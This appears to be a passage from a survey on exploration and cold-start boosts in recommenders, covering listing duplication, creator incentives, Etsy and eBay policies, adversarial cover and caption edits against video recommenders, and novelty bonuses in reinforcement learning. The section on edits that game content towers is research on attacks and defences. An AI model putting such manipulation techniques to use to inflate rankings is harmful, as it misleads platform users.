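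Copying their own items helps weak sellers most. In a simulation of five sellers whose items succeeded between 50% and 90% of the time, copies raised the weakest seller's revenue far more sharply than the strongest seller's. The strongest item gets most of the traffic anyway, so its copies mainly delay trials of the other items.

Platforms can look for duplicates and ban them, as the marketplaces in the next section do, but detection makes mistakes and costs money. Shin and colleagues' alternative, *Hierarchical UCB* (H-UCB), needs to know only who owns each listing. It first treats each seller as a single arm and picks the seller with the highest value of

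R(i) + √(2 ln t / N(i)),

where t is the current round, R(i) is the average reward over all of seller i's listings, and N(i) is the number of times the algorithm has picked the seller. It then runs a second UCB among that seller's listings, using N(i) as its clock. Ten copies of the slow kettle still give their owner a 6% average and one seller-level bonus, so the copies divide about 1,600 showings between them.

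Copying is a risk for a seller with several different products, because it spreads that seller's showings over more listings and makes it harder for the algorithm to find the best one. If all the products are identical, copying makes no difference. The proof shows only that copying never helps, so Shin and colleagues suggest a tiny fee per listing, which would make copying a loss even when the products are identical.

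When every seller knows their best product and lists only that, H-UCB's regret grows with ln T and the number of sellers, so it does no noticeably worse than ordinary UCB. It does worse when sellers enter copies of their products anyway. In one simulation, every seller had three products, and even the two strongest sellers entered many copies, mostly of their weaker items. H-UCB's regret grew almost in proportion to time because it didn't give the best seller enough trials to find the good product among hundreds of poor listings.

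A more robust version, RH-UCB, considers only a random sample of each seller's listings and explores sellers much more. It succeeded in that simulation but did worse than H-UCB when only the weakest seller copied. Its regret grows as √T·ln T, while H-UCB's grows as ln T when sellers behave well. In the worst case over all possible sets of products, RH-UCB's regret grows as T^(3/4)·ln T, compared with √T for the best algorithms when nobody copies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of about 31,600 over a million rounds instead of 1,000. The guarantee also requires that copies of each seller's best product make up at least a fixed share of that seller's listings.

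Both versions depend on sellers being harder to duplicate than listings, for instance because each seller account requires a bank account or official identification. Otherwise, a seller can open ten accounts and get ten seller-level bonuses. The same problem arises when one company submits several private variants of a language model to a public arena.

### Sellers who don't know which product is best

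A video maker rarely knows which of two new videos people will like. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2025) assumes that sellers know only the distribution from which the quality of their products is drawn. Under this assumption, H-UCB no longer rules out a gain from copying, and ordinary UCB can reward copying even when there is only one seller.

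For example, suppose a creator has two videos, one that everyone clicks on and one that nobody clicks on, but can't tell which is which. Over seven rounds, UCB shows the bad video twice, so the creator gets five clicks. The creator then uploads a second copy of one video, chosen at random, before the seven rounds are run again. If the copied video is the good one, UCB shows the bad video only once and the creator gets six clicks. If it is the bad one, UCB shows each bad copy once and the creator gets five. Copying therefore raises the expected number of clicks from 5 to 5.5.

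Over nine rounds the effect reverses because UCB returns to both bad copies, which lowers expected earnings from 7 to 6.5. UCB's return visits follow a predictable schedule, so creators who know when the trial ends can find cases where copying helps them.

To keep sellers from gaining by copying their listings, Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi set the amount of exploration in advance. Their algorithm gives every seller the same number of trials and divides them equally among the seller's listings. It then commits to the seller with the best average, discards what it has learned about that seller's individual listings, and tests them again before settling on one. With enough trials, it almost never commits to the wrong listing, so copies waste trials without improving the outcome.

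Giving each listing enough trials can take a great many visits. The proof uses (2/Δ²)·L·ln(2T) trials per listing, where L is the largest number of original products any seller has and Δ is the smallest possible difference between two products' success rates. With two products per seller, a difference of 0.05 and a million visits, this is about 23,000 trials per listing. Ten such sellers would use up roughly 460,000 visits before the algorithm commits to any of them. The basic version also must be given Δ, and the proof allows only a limited set of possible success rates. For large T, regret grows as √(T ln T), about as fast as under RH-UCB.

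### Profiles that attract or divert trials

Many platforms decide whom to try based on what candidates say about themselves. In *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026), a hiring platform has a limited number of interviews to find the best applicant. Each applicant submits a profile, which is a list of numbers. An applicant's true performance is a weighted sum of the numbers in their real profile, but the platform doesn't know the weights.

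The most efficient algorithms for this problem choose the interviews that reveal most about the weights. If several applicants' profiles together cover everything in another applicant's profile, these algorithms can estimate that applicant's performance from the others' interviews, without interviewing the applicant. Weak applicants can exploit this by coordinating false profiles around the strongest applicant, who then gets no interviews. Li and Zhong prove that no statistical test of the reported profiles alone can detect this manipulation.

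The proposed remedy is to ignore the profiles when assigning interviews. With 16 applicants and 640 interviews, the algorithm uses four stages of 160. Each applicant gets 10 interviews in the first stage, and those who remain get 20, 40 and then 80 each in the later stages. After each stage, the algorithm removes anyone whose interview results differ too much from what the reported profile predicts. Ignoring the profiles when assigning interviews gives up the efficiency of learning about one applicant from another. The analysis assumes the worst case, in which applicants know the algorithm and the true weights.

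### Why slow learning discourages effort

So far, each product's true quality has been fixed. Creators who upload every week decide each time how much work to put in, and a cautious learning algorithm gives them little reason to work hard. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models P creators who each make something new in every round. Effort p reduces a creator's payoff by p^c, where c is at least 1, and being recommended adds 1. A payoff one round later is worth only a fraction β as much to them. The platform chooses whom to recommend before it learns anything about the new content, so effort in one round can affect only later recommendations.

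The platform in the first case uses *LinHedge*. This algorithm adds up how much each creator's past content would have suited the current user, multiplies the total by a learning rate η, and recommends creators with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the result. With a small probability γ, it picks a creator at random instead. In any *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no creator gains by changing only their own plan, effort in round t is at most

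[ η·(1 − γ)·β(1 − β^(T−t)) / (1 − β) ]^(1/(c−1)),

with η taken at round t + 1.

Standard algorithms reduce the learning rate roughly as 1/√t so that recent results don't sway them too much. A good video therefore takes effort today but barely changes the creator's chances tomorrow, and discounting makes its later effects count for less. With β = 0.9, c = 2 and almost no random picks, the limit on effort when many rounds remain is about 9/√t, or 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. Random exploration lowers the limit a little further, since a random pick doesn't depend on quality. With *LinEXP3*, which learns only from the content it recommends, the limit also falls towards zero, but more slowly.

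If the platform raises the learning rate to solve this, a stable outcome may not exist. Hu and colleagues instead add a threshold and permanently stop recommending any creator whose effort falls below it. If all P creators stay, each is recommended with probability 1/P in each round. A creator who slacks off saves today's effort but loses all later earnings, so meeting the threshold is worthwhile as long as it is below (β/P)^(1/c). With ten creators and the numbers above, that limit is 0.3. Over a long enough run, every creator puts in just the required effort in every round except the last, when there are no later earnings to lose. If the platform sets the threshold too high, creators prefer to slack off and accept the ban.

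With more creators, each has less to lose, and at 100 creators the highest workable threshold falls to about 0.095. A more complex algorithm gives each creator an individual standard and a group of users to serve, which reduces direct competition and allows higher standards. In the extreme case, this algorithm lets a single creator win every user.

These punishing algorithms receive exact measurements of the quality of everything creators make, including items they didn't recommend. They also use β, c and P to set the threshold, and creators choose their entire sequence of work at the start. A real platform has only a few noisy clicks to judge quality by, so a permanent ban after one bad result would also remove good creators who were unlucky.

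The threat of removal can also work when the platform has to learn quality from noisy feedback. In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) let each seller choose a click rate s, for instance by exaggerating a headline more or less, while the value μ that users get after clicking stays fixed. In one of their examples, the platform's benefit is sμ − 5(s − μ)², so it gains from clicks but loses when headlines promise too much. If the best item has μ = 0.8, the ideal click rate is 0.88. But if the platform always shows the item with the highest μ, that item's seller has no reason to hold back and pushes the click rate to 1. The platform then loses 0.072 per round compared with the ideal rate, even though it knew from the start which item was best.

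Their algorithm, UCB-S, removes sellers whose click rates stray too far from the ideal for their estimated value, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Its regret grows roughly as √(KT) in every Nash equilibrium, but real sellers may never reach an equilibrium. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) presents algorithms, for settings such as online labour markets, that encourage good work and still guarantee the platform some total reward when workers don't behave as the theory predicts.

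Exploration can reward effort if the result of the trial depends on quality. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) models a creator who chooses quality once, before release, and a platform that guarantees a set number of early showings. Creators who get enough clicks receive much wider exposure and may also receive a cash bounty. Suppose a video gets 50 showings and needs five clicks to pass. Raising its click rate from 6% to 12% then raises its chance of passing from 18% to 73%. If the platform required only one click, the same improvement would raise the chance from 95% to almost 100%, so the creator would have little reason to make it.

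Nguyen finds that a fixed number of guaranteed showings gives the strongest incentive when they come as early as possible. The main model assumes that nobody can manipulate the clicks. This matters because the 6% video can expect three genuine clicks, so buying two more would usually be enough to win the prize.

### More randomness and more mainstream content

Exploration also affects what kind of content creators make. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) studied a model they call an *exposure game*. They found that in this model, showing more random items discourages unusual work, even though it gives such work a better chance of being seen.

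The recommender represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and scores how well they match. It shows an item with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ, the *temperature*, sets how random the choice is. Choosing between two items that score 0.9 and 0.5 for a user, it shows the first 98% of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 60% at τ = 1. Creators choose the style of their items to get as much exposure as possible, but they can't raise scores by making their items better for everyone.

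Suppose 60% of users want only drama, 40% want only documentaries, and two creators both make a blend that matches the average user. Each gets half the exposure. If one of them switches to pure drama, the result depends on the temperature:

| Temperature τ | Share of exposure after switching to pure drama |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 1 | 47% |

At a low temperature, an item that suits drama fans slightly better than its rivals wins nearly all of them, so creators benefit from specializing. At a high temperature, a specialist gains only a few drama fans and loses a larger number of documentary fans. An item's exposure then depends almost entirely on its average score across all users, which is highest for the blend. Hron and colleagues prove that, at high enough temperatures, if every creator makes content for the average user, none can gain more than a tiny amount by switching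 to something else.

They then fitted recommenders to film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM, and let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their items step by step. At a temperature of τ = 1, the creators bunched together on both datasets. At lower temperatures, some formed small groups but most stayed apart. On LastFM, higher temperatures also seemed to favour content closer to that of male artists, who outnumber women in the data.

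The creators were simulated, knew every user's tastes, and could place their items exactly where they wanted. The recommender is also fixed, so it never learns from its random choices. In a system that does learn, randomness might help a niche item find its audience, and the system could then show it less randomly. The results therefore apply best to platforms that keep randomizing at a steady rate. Temperature also represents other things that spread attention across items, such as users scrolling past the top one.

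Creators can change how much they produce as well as their style. In *User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs* (2024), more accurate recommendations please users immediately but weaken creators' motivation to produce, which could harm the platform later. The paper proposes balancing the two effects by adjusting the strength of exploration separately for each user. If both models are right, a platform that makes recommendations more random for every user could get more videos but less variety among them.

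## Boosts for new items in marketplaces and video feeds

The sellers in these models know how the platform chooses what to show, but real sellers have to work it out from help pages, forum advice and their own sales. On Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, some sellers concluded that they benefit from making an old listing look new.

### Renewed listings on Etsy

Until August 2011, Etsy's search put the most recently listed items first by default. Renewing a listing counted as listing it again, so a seller could return an old item to the top for 20 cents. A shop that renewed 50 items every day paid $10 a day. The rule favoured renewed items even when Etsy already had plenty of data on them, so Etsy learned nothing from showing them again.

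Etsy then made relevance to the search words the default sort order. *etsy relavancy what is it* (2011), a blog's copy of a trade-press article, quotes an Etsy administrator as saying that sellers who paid for more renewals should not displace relevant items. In Etsy's tests, shoppers were 4.4% more likely to click on a listing when results were sorted by relevance, and they viewed 5.5% more listings per search visit. These figures can't show how much harm the renewals did, because sorting by date would serve shoppers badly even if nobody paid to renew.

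Recency still had some effect after the change, especially in broad searches, and the four newest items had their own section at the top of the page. Some sellers kept renewing their items. In an undated forum thread, *Why Renewing Items is Still Important as Ever*, a seller who had recommended the practice in an e-book told others to continue. One seller replied that their daily views rose from around 200 to 400 after they renewed six items and added two new ones. Another had experimented to find the best times of day to renew. These accounts show only what sellers believed. The shop whose views doubled had also added new products, and traffic to a small shop can double for many other reasons.

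In December 2017 Etsy's chief executive, Josh Silverman, told sellers in an online chat that new shops and new listings get a search boost "for a very brief time to give them a chance to be seen". According to ChannelX's *New Etsy Shops and listings get a boost in search* (2017), a trade news report, he said Etsy had done this for the past few years. Etsy (2018) explained in a podcast for sellers that its search ranks listings partly by a quality score, which reflects how many of the people who click on an item buy it. A new listing has no score, so Etsy gives it a small, temporary boost to find out how shoppers respond.

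Etsy also boosted renewed listings, which is harder to justify as exploration. The boost depended on the listing's date, which a seller can change for a small fee. A renewed listing may already have hundreds of clicks on record, and showing it again teaches Etsy little unless the seller has changed the photographs or the price. Renewing a listing would not affect its bonus under UCB, because that bonus depends on how often the algorithm has already tried an arm.

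The podcast's hosts called the advice to renew every day a myth. They confirmed that the boost exists but did not think renewing was a very effective way to improve a listing's ranking, and told sellers to work on their keywords and on turning clicks into purchases. Etsy gave no supporting figures. It collects a fee for each renewal, so discouraging renewals went against its short-term interest, though it also had reason to stop sellers from cluttering the search results. The claim is plausible, since the boost soon ends and the quality score then matters more. The boost could even lower that score if few of the extra visitors buy. But a seller who pays a few cents for more views may still profit without any lasting effect on rank, and nobody in this exchange reported how many views a renewal brings. Etsy also did not say how many sellers renewed daily, so the podcast shows only that the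 advice was common enough for Etsy to answer it.

An Etsy help page online in 2024 still listed recency as a ranking factor, measured from when a seller listed or relisted the item. Etsy said this kept results fresh for frequent shoppers, a purpose unrelated to learning. *The State of Etsy SEO in 2026* (2026), a guide by RankHero, which sells listing tools, summarizes Etsy's more recent guidance. Under that guidance, the boost lasts from a few hours to a few days, depending on how much people search, and is smaller for renewed listings than for new ones. Etsy still tells sellers that renewing or creating listings only for the boost is ineffective.

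A smaller boost for renewals makes sense if the aim is to learn, because Etsy already has some data on those listings. RankHero also reports that Etsy may cap how often one shop or listing appears at the top of results for a given shopper or search term. Such a cap would limit what a shop can gain by renewing everything at once, much like H-UCB's rule of choosing a seller before a listing.

A seller whose item has sold poorly may be able to avoid the smaller boost by deleting the listing and creating it again. According to Etsy's help page, a new listing starts with a neutral quality score that has no effect on its placement, so relisting would clear the item's poor record unless Etsy recognizes the item.

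### eBay's ban on duplicates

eBay deals with replication mainly by forbidding it. Under eBay's *Duplicate listings policy*, updated in December 2023, a seller can have only one fixed-price listing for an identical item at a time. Using a second username, choosing another category or adding a trivial bonus item doesn't make the copy acceptable. Auctions are different. A seller can create several for identical items, but buyers see only one without bids at any moment, and the next appears when that one receives a bid or ends. The copies wait in a queue instead of taking up several places in the results.

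eBay says the purpose is to show buyers a wide range of sellers and to stop any one of them from dominating search. The policy is therefore evidence that copying is a problem on a large marketplace, but not that sellers copy listings to collect a boost for new items. Copies would crowd the results even in a system that never explored.

ChannelX's *eBay UK Autumn Seller Release* (2018) reported that, from July 2018, eBay began ranking all of a seller's listings lower in search if any were duplicates. If eBay had only removed the copies, a seller would have lost little by trying. With the penalty, a seller with 200 listings who adds one copy puts the visibility of all 200 at risk. The 2023 policy presents its rules as a way to get a good position in Best Match, eBay's ordering of search results. But its examples of what eBay may do to offenders are removal, warnings, restrictions and suspension,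 so it isn't clear whether eBay still lowers the ranking of all their listings.

Sellers who commented on the ChannelX report described both kinds of mistake a duplicate detector can make. One blamed listing software that occasionally posts an item twice. A seller of vinyl singles wondered whether eBay would treat two pressings as the same record, although collectors care about the difference. A third complained that eBay didn't tell sellers which listing had triggered the penalty. Another commenter said a competitor with about ten accounts had lost around 500 listings after complaints but was still doing the same thing three years later, and another described a large seller with seven accounts. These last two claims come from rivals, and eBay had no chance to answer them. If they are accurate, the ban shares H-UCB's weakness against sellers with several accounts.

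### Judging a video by its cover

A shop can wait a few days for clicks on a new product, but a short-video platform receives far more uploads than it can test on viewers, so it has to predict which ones to show early. Recommenders commonly do this with a *content tower*, a neural network that converts a video's cover, title and frames into a list of numbers. The system compares this list with a similar one for each user to rank the video. A creator who can influence the prediction gains exposure without faking clicks.

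Early attacks altered the pixels of item images. Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson studied them in 2021 in recommenders that use product images to cope with cold start. Video platforms are partly protected by accident, because they compress every upload and lose fine detail. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a pixel attack designed with full knowledge of the model. The attack put videos in the top 500 recommendations for 91.5% of targeted users before compression and 0.6% after it.

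Wang and colleagues then tried edits that any creator could make by hand and that survive compression. A program could put a caption of two to five words on the cover, add a sticker cut from a popular cover, shift the colours, crop the picture, and append three hashtags to the title. It could not change the video, create fake views or control other accounts. A language model wrote the captions, using titles popular with the audience the creator wanted to reach.

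Every edited video went through a simulated platform that compressed it by a random amount, resized it to between 540 and 1,080 pixels wide, cropped it to a phone's proportions half the time, and saved the images as JPEGs of varying quality. The attack first tried 120 random combinations of edits and averaged each one's effect over four simulated uploads and 500 users. It then tried 80 variations of the best combination, for example by moving the caption or changing its size. Wang and colleagues measured the final version on 1,000 other users, with new random compression.

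The researchers used MicroLens-100K, a public dataset with 19,738 short videos and 719,405 comments by 100,000 users. They removed all comments from 1,000 videos to make them look new, and attacked 300 of these. In each attack, they tried to promote a video to fans of games, anime, or film and television, whatever the video was about. With a tower that read only the cover and title, the edits raised a video's position by an average of 32.0 percentile points, or about 6,300 places in the catalogue.

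Much of that movement happens far down the ranking, where no viewer would notice it. A more informative measure is the share of target users who had the video in their top 500, which rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. Even so, 500 videos is more than most people watch in a sitting.

### Random words work nearly as well

Only a small part of the gain seems to come from captions making a video look like it belongs to another topic, as when a cooking video gets a gaming caption. When Wang and colleagues repeated the whole search with random words in place of the chosen captions and hashtags, the videos still rose by 25.7 points, about 80% of the original gain. The edited videos also rose by 25.6 points among users outside the target groups, even though the captions had nothing to do with their interests.

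Most of the gain therefore comes from the tower overrating some kinds of visible text, which a search through 200 versions of a cover will find regardless of what the words mean. Ordinary improvements to the picture produced no gain. Cover text and hashtags were the strongest single edits. In a pilot test, each added 15 to 20 points, and together they added about 30.

The result was similar with a second image-and-text model, where the edits gained 34.3 points and random words gained 26.3. Both gains were smaller in a hybrid recommender that also learns from the viewing records of established videos. The edits gained 19.3 points there and random words gained 12.2, so the meaning of the edits accounted for a larger share of their gain.

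The attacker in these tests could look up exactly how the recommender scored each version for sample users, which real creators rarely can. Wang and colleagues also let the attacker choose an edit using a substitute model, then applied it to the real target, where it still gained 24.0 points. A creator could therefore test edits on their own model, provided that it overrates much the same things as the platform's model.

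### What robust training costs

A common defence is to train the recommender on manipulated examples until it stops responding to them. Older versions of this defence add small artificial changes to the numbers that represent an image or title. A caption changes those numbers much more, but larger artificial changes ruined the recommendations.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a stronger version, *strategic training*, that uses realistic edits. They paired established videos with unrelated audiences and prepared 12 edited versions of the video for each of 8,000 pairs. At regular intervals during training, they selected the version that the current model scored highest for that audience, which is roughly what a clever creator would upload. Training then penalized any difference between the scores of the edited and unedited versions. To keep the model responsive to real changes, another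 term required a video's score to rise when footage popular with the audience replaced half of it.

The comparison of defences used a tower that reads the video frames as well as the cover and title. In the table, "ranking quality" (NDCG@10) measures how high in the first ten recommendations the system places a video that the user later commented on. "New videos found" is the share of cases in which a new video that a user commented on was among that user's top 100 recommendations.

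| Training method | Ranking quality, established videos | New videos found | Gain from edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0475 | 11.3% | 29.2 points |
| Artificial changes to images and text together (UAT-MC) | 0.0413 | 14.2% | 16.5 points |
| Artificial changes, simpler method (AMR) | 0.0304 | 14.9% | 2.4 points |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 11.4% | 16.4 points |
| Reads only the video frames | 0.0210 | 17.0% | 0 |

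Strategic training removes a little under half of the gain and lowers ranking quality by about 14%. AMR nearly eliminates the gain but lowers ranking quality by 36%. Ranking quality falls because covers and titles contain accurate information about established videos, and a model that learns to disregard them loses it. Hiding the text on covers leaves the gain at 29.6 points because the titles and hashtags are still there.

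Strategic training penalizes the model when an edit moves a score in either direction. When only increases were penalized, the model learned to recognize edited covers and lower all their scores, which gave the attack a negative gain but also hurt honest creators. When a creator merely repeated the video's own title on the cover, the video fell by 39.6 points among people who had commented on it, compared with 6.7 points under the two-sided penalty. The undefended tower already lowered such videos by 10.3 points, so the smaller drop can't be attributed to the defence. Wang and colleagues tested only this honest edit, and subtitles or colour correction might fare differently.

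How much ranking quality falls also depends on the recommender. In the hybrid system, strategic training cut the gain from 20.5 points to 4.8 and lowered ranking quality by only about 1%. A platform with good viewing records for its established videos needs their covers and titles less, so it loses less ranking quality by training the model to disregard them.

### Scoring the video instead

The last row of the table suggests another approach, because a tower that uses only the frames performs poorly on established videos but best on new ones. Wang and colleagues propose a defence, *Evidence-First Ranking*, that uses a separate model for each group.

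For a new video, the system samples 16 frames spread over its whole length and blurs any text in them, so that a creator can't simply move the caption from the cover into the video. It averages the frames, weighting each by the share of running time it represents, and converts the average into a list of numbers ẑ of length 1. The cover, title and hashtags can add only a limited correction:

z = ẑ + γ·σ·r.

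Here r is a list of numbers computed from the packaging, with length at most 1. The factor σ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction when the packaging doesn't match anything in the frames. The platform chooses γ. A user's score for the video is the inner product of z with the user's own list, which has length 1. The inner product of r with the user's list is between -1 and 1, so the packaging can move the score by at most γ in either direction, whatever the caption or sticker.

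The platform still has to combine new and established videos in one feed, although two different models score them. Each model ranks the whole catalogue, and the system merges the two rankings by percentile, so a new video in the frame model's top 3% sits beside an established one in the usual recommender's top 3%. When Wang and colleagues merged standardized scores instead, new videos took 46% of the top ten places and ranking quality fell by 34%.

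The limit on the score also limits the rank. The table's "guaranteed maximum" is the rank the video would have if its packaging earned the full γ, averaged over users in the target audience. Ranking quality is measured on the merged feed, where new videos compete with established ones.

| System | Ranking quality | New videos found | Gain from edits | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 11.3% | 29.2 points | none |
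| Frames only for new videos (γ = 0) | 0.0454 | 16.4% | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 17.0% | 5.4 points | 7.5 points |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 16.8% | 10.9 points | 16.4 points |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 15.6% | 17.4 points | 27.7 points |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 14.1% | 23.4 points | 38.8 points |

With γ at 0.02, the gain from an attack falls by 81% and the system finds 50% more new videos, but ranking quality falls by about 4%. Without a defence, 69% of the 900 attacks gained more than 20 points, and the most successful gained 78. With γ at 0.02, none gained more than 12.

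However, Wang and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 before they saw any results. At that setting, the edits still gain 17.4 points, slightly more than under strategic training, though the recommendations are better. γ = 0.02 looks best partly because it was picked after the results were known. It also isn't obvious that the packaging should count at all. Compared with using the frames alone, γ = 0.02 finds about six more new videos per thousand cases but lets manipulation gain 5.4 points.

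The improvement in finding new videos may be specific to MicroLens. On a second, smaller dataset, the defence again reduced the gain from edits, from 31.6 points to 5.0, but found no more new videos than the undefended system. With the other image-and-text model, it found about 16% fewer. Some videos, such as a slideshow with spoken commentary, are hard to judge from frames alone, and the system doesn't yet use sound.

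Creators can also change the video itself. Replacing 5% of a video's running time with popular footage gained it 3.4 points, and replacing half gained it 23.9. A recommender should respond to real changes in content, so limits on packaging cannot prevent this. The platform would need a way to detect copied footage.

All these results come from stored data. The dataset has comments but no record of what each user saw, and nobody checked whether the edited covers looked like something a creator would publish. The recommender had only one stage, whereas a large platform usually passes the first selection to another model. The simulation also ends with the ranking, before any viewer reacts. On a live platform, people who clicked on a misleading cover might leave after two seconds, and the system would then learn to rank the video lower. The edits win the first round of exposure, but how much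 of it lasts would depend on how quickly the platform reacts to disappointed viewers.

### Users who manage their own cold start

New users go through a cold start too. The platform shows them a mixture of content and infers their tastes from what they watch. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports an online survey of TikTok users in which nearly 60% said they deliberately choose what to watch or like in order to influence what they see later. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and may know more about algorithms than most people.

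Some participants tried to get more of certain videos, and others hid real interests from the feed. One watched videos in the "correct" category to the end, even dull ones, and carefully skipped the others. Another gave likes to animal videos and comedy to get away from dark content. One hid an interest in religion, preferring to read about it somewhere less frivolous, and another avoided videos about retail because they were a reminder of work.

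In the model that Haupt and colleagues built from these answers, the platform first commits to a policy that turns a user's viewing record into a recommendation. During the cold start, the user decides how often to watch each type of content. The platform then sees how many items of each type the user watched, which depends partly on chance, and applies the policy. The user's total benefit is their enjoyment during the cold start plus their enjoyment of what the platform recommends afterward. The platform and the user have the same goal, so any harm in the model comes from the difficulty of communicating tastes through clicks.

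Suppose 90% of new users are sports fans and 10% are opera fans, and the platform shows each user one opera clip and one comedy clip. Sports fans watch the opera clip 10% of the time, and opera fans watch it 70% of the time. Sports fans watch the comedy clip 80% of the time, and opera fans watch it 60% of the time. The platform assumes that everyone watches what they like.

Among 100 newcomers, about 9 sports fans and 7 opera fans watch the opera clip. If one of these viewers also watches the comedy clip, the chance that they are an opera fan is only 37%, so the platform recommends sport. The chance is 61% if they skip the comedy, and the platform then recommends opera. An opera fan who understands this will skip a comedy clip they would have enjoyed in order to get opera recommendations.

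Haupt and colleagues prove that minority users behave this way when the platform doesn't expect it. They watch too much of the content associated with their group, including items they dislike, and may avoid mainstream content altogether. Majority users have less reason to do this because the platform's default guess already suits them. The strategy can also leave other members of the same group worse off.

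The paper proposes three remedies. The first is to recommend minority content more often than the evidence supports. In the example, the platform might show opera to everyone who watched the opera clip, but then 9 sports fans would get opera along with the 7 people who want it. The second is to promise to ignore what people do with content that almost everybody likes, as if they were browsing in a private mode. Opera fans could then enjoy the comedy without the platform taking them for sports fans, though it would still have only one opera clip to judge their tastes by.

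The third remedy is to choose better material for the cold start. If the platform replaced the comedy with a second opera clip, a newcomer who watched both would have an 84% chance of being an opera fan. But most sports fans would sit through two clips they don't want. Haupt and colleagues therefore recommend early content that distinguishes between groups but is still likely to appeal to the user.

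In the model, the platform stops learning when the cold start ends. Real platforms keep learning, so users have later chances to correct a mistaken impression and must keep up any pretence for longer.

### Boosting other people's feeds

Most recommenders also use one person's behaviour to predict what similar people will like, so users can affect each other's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence what others see. Some users do this in organized campaigns. Readers on TikTok, for example, have encouraged each other to engage with books by marginalized authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these books. Like strategic sellers, these users adapt their behaviour to the learning rule, but they do so mostly to benefit others.

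Fedorova and colleagues ask when such a campaign would work. In their model, the platform keeps a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. It can't collect every rating, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest as noise. How strong a pattern must be to be kept depends on how much the platform explores. When it explores too little, it discards the tastes of a small group with unusual preferences and gives the group's members whatever the majority likes.

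The opera fans also illustrate this. Suppose 90 users rate sport 1 and opera 0, while 10 do the reverse. The strength of a pattern is its *singular value*, which in this simple case is the square root of the number of users who share it, or about 9.5 for sport and 3.2 for opera. If the platform keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it predicts that nobody wants opera and recommends sport to everyone.

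Now 20 sports fans help by rating opera too. If they rate it 0.5, the weaker pattern rises to about 3.7, and nothing changes. If they rate it 0.7, the pattern rises to about 4.1 and survives, so the opera fans get opera. The 20 helpers still rate sport higher and continue to get sport. But if they exaggerate and rate opera above 1, the platform will wrongly infer that they prefer it. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a rating high enough to preserve the pattern but low enough to avoid this error, when such a rating exists and the participants share information about their preferences.

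In the example, the campaign improves ten people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse. Although it is a protest against the algorithm, it also benefits the platform if the platform wants accurate recommendations. If the platform only wants activity, it still benefits, because the campaign raises the sum of all ratings from 100 to 114. The campaign is useful only because the platform explored too little to discover the opera fans by itself.

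The same arithmetic would apply to a seller who hires 20 accounts to rate a product, and the platform would receive identical data. Fedorova and colleagues say their model could help analyse bots and coordinated negative reviews. Whether hired ratings improve recommendations depends on whether people really want the item.

They also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015 based on what each user had already read. Without a campaign, it mostly recommended popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones. In the campaign, each participant added one of ten niche books to their shelf, along with older books by one, three or seven of the chosen authors. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved significantly, and the model's overall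 accuracy hardly changed. But the participants were 80% of all the users whose main interest was the 30 most popular books, and few real campaigns could recruit such a large share.

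## Novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning

A new-item boost gives exposure to things a recommender knows little about. A novelty bonus similarly draws a reinforcement-learning program, called an *agent*, towards places it hardly knows. In a maze where the only task reward is one point at the exit, the agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places along the way:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus.

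The bonus's weight can shrink during training. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a persistent bonus can pull the agent's final behaviour away from the real task.

A *count-based* bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has taken an action in a *state*, such as a position in the maze. A common choice is 1/√N, which is 1 the first time, 0.1 the hundredth time and 0.01 the ten-thousandth time. Counting works badly with camera images, which rarely repeat exactly, so designers often use a *prediction-error* bonus instead. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see after each action, and the bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and what it then sees. The bonus disappears in a familiar corridor because the model has learned to predict what the agent will see there.

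*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction-error bonuses in 54 environments. Agents trained on the bonus alone scored higher than random play in at least 70% of the Atari games, although the score was not part of their reward. In a maze of nine rooms, agents started in the room farthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

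### Why a television keeps paying

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel at random.

Suppose the television has ten equally likely channels, and the bonus is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent's model gave to the picture that appeared. After enough viewing, the model gives each channel a probability of 1/10. It has nothing left to learn, but every change of channel still gives the agent a bonus of −ln(1/10), or about 2.3. If a door always opens, the model soon gives that outcome a probability close to 1, and the bonus falls almost to zero. A perfect model's average bonus equals the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of its randomness, so a television with 100 equally likely channels would give an average bonus of about 4.6. A bonus based on squared error has the same flaw, because even the best prediction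 of a random picture is usually wrong.

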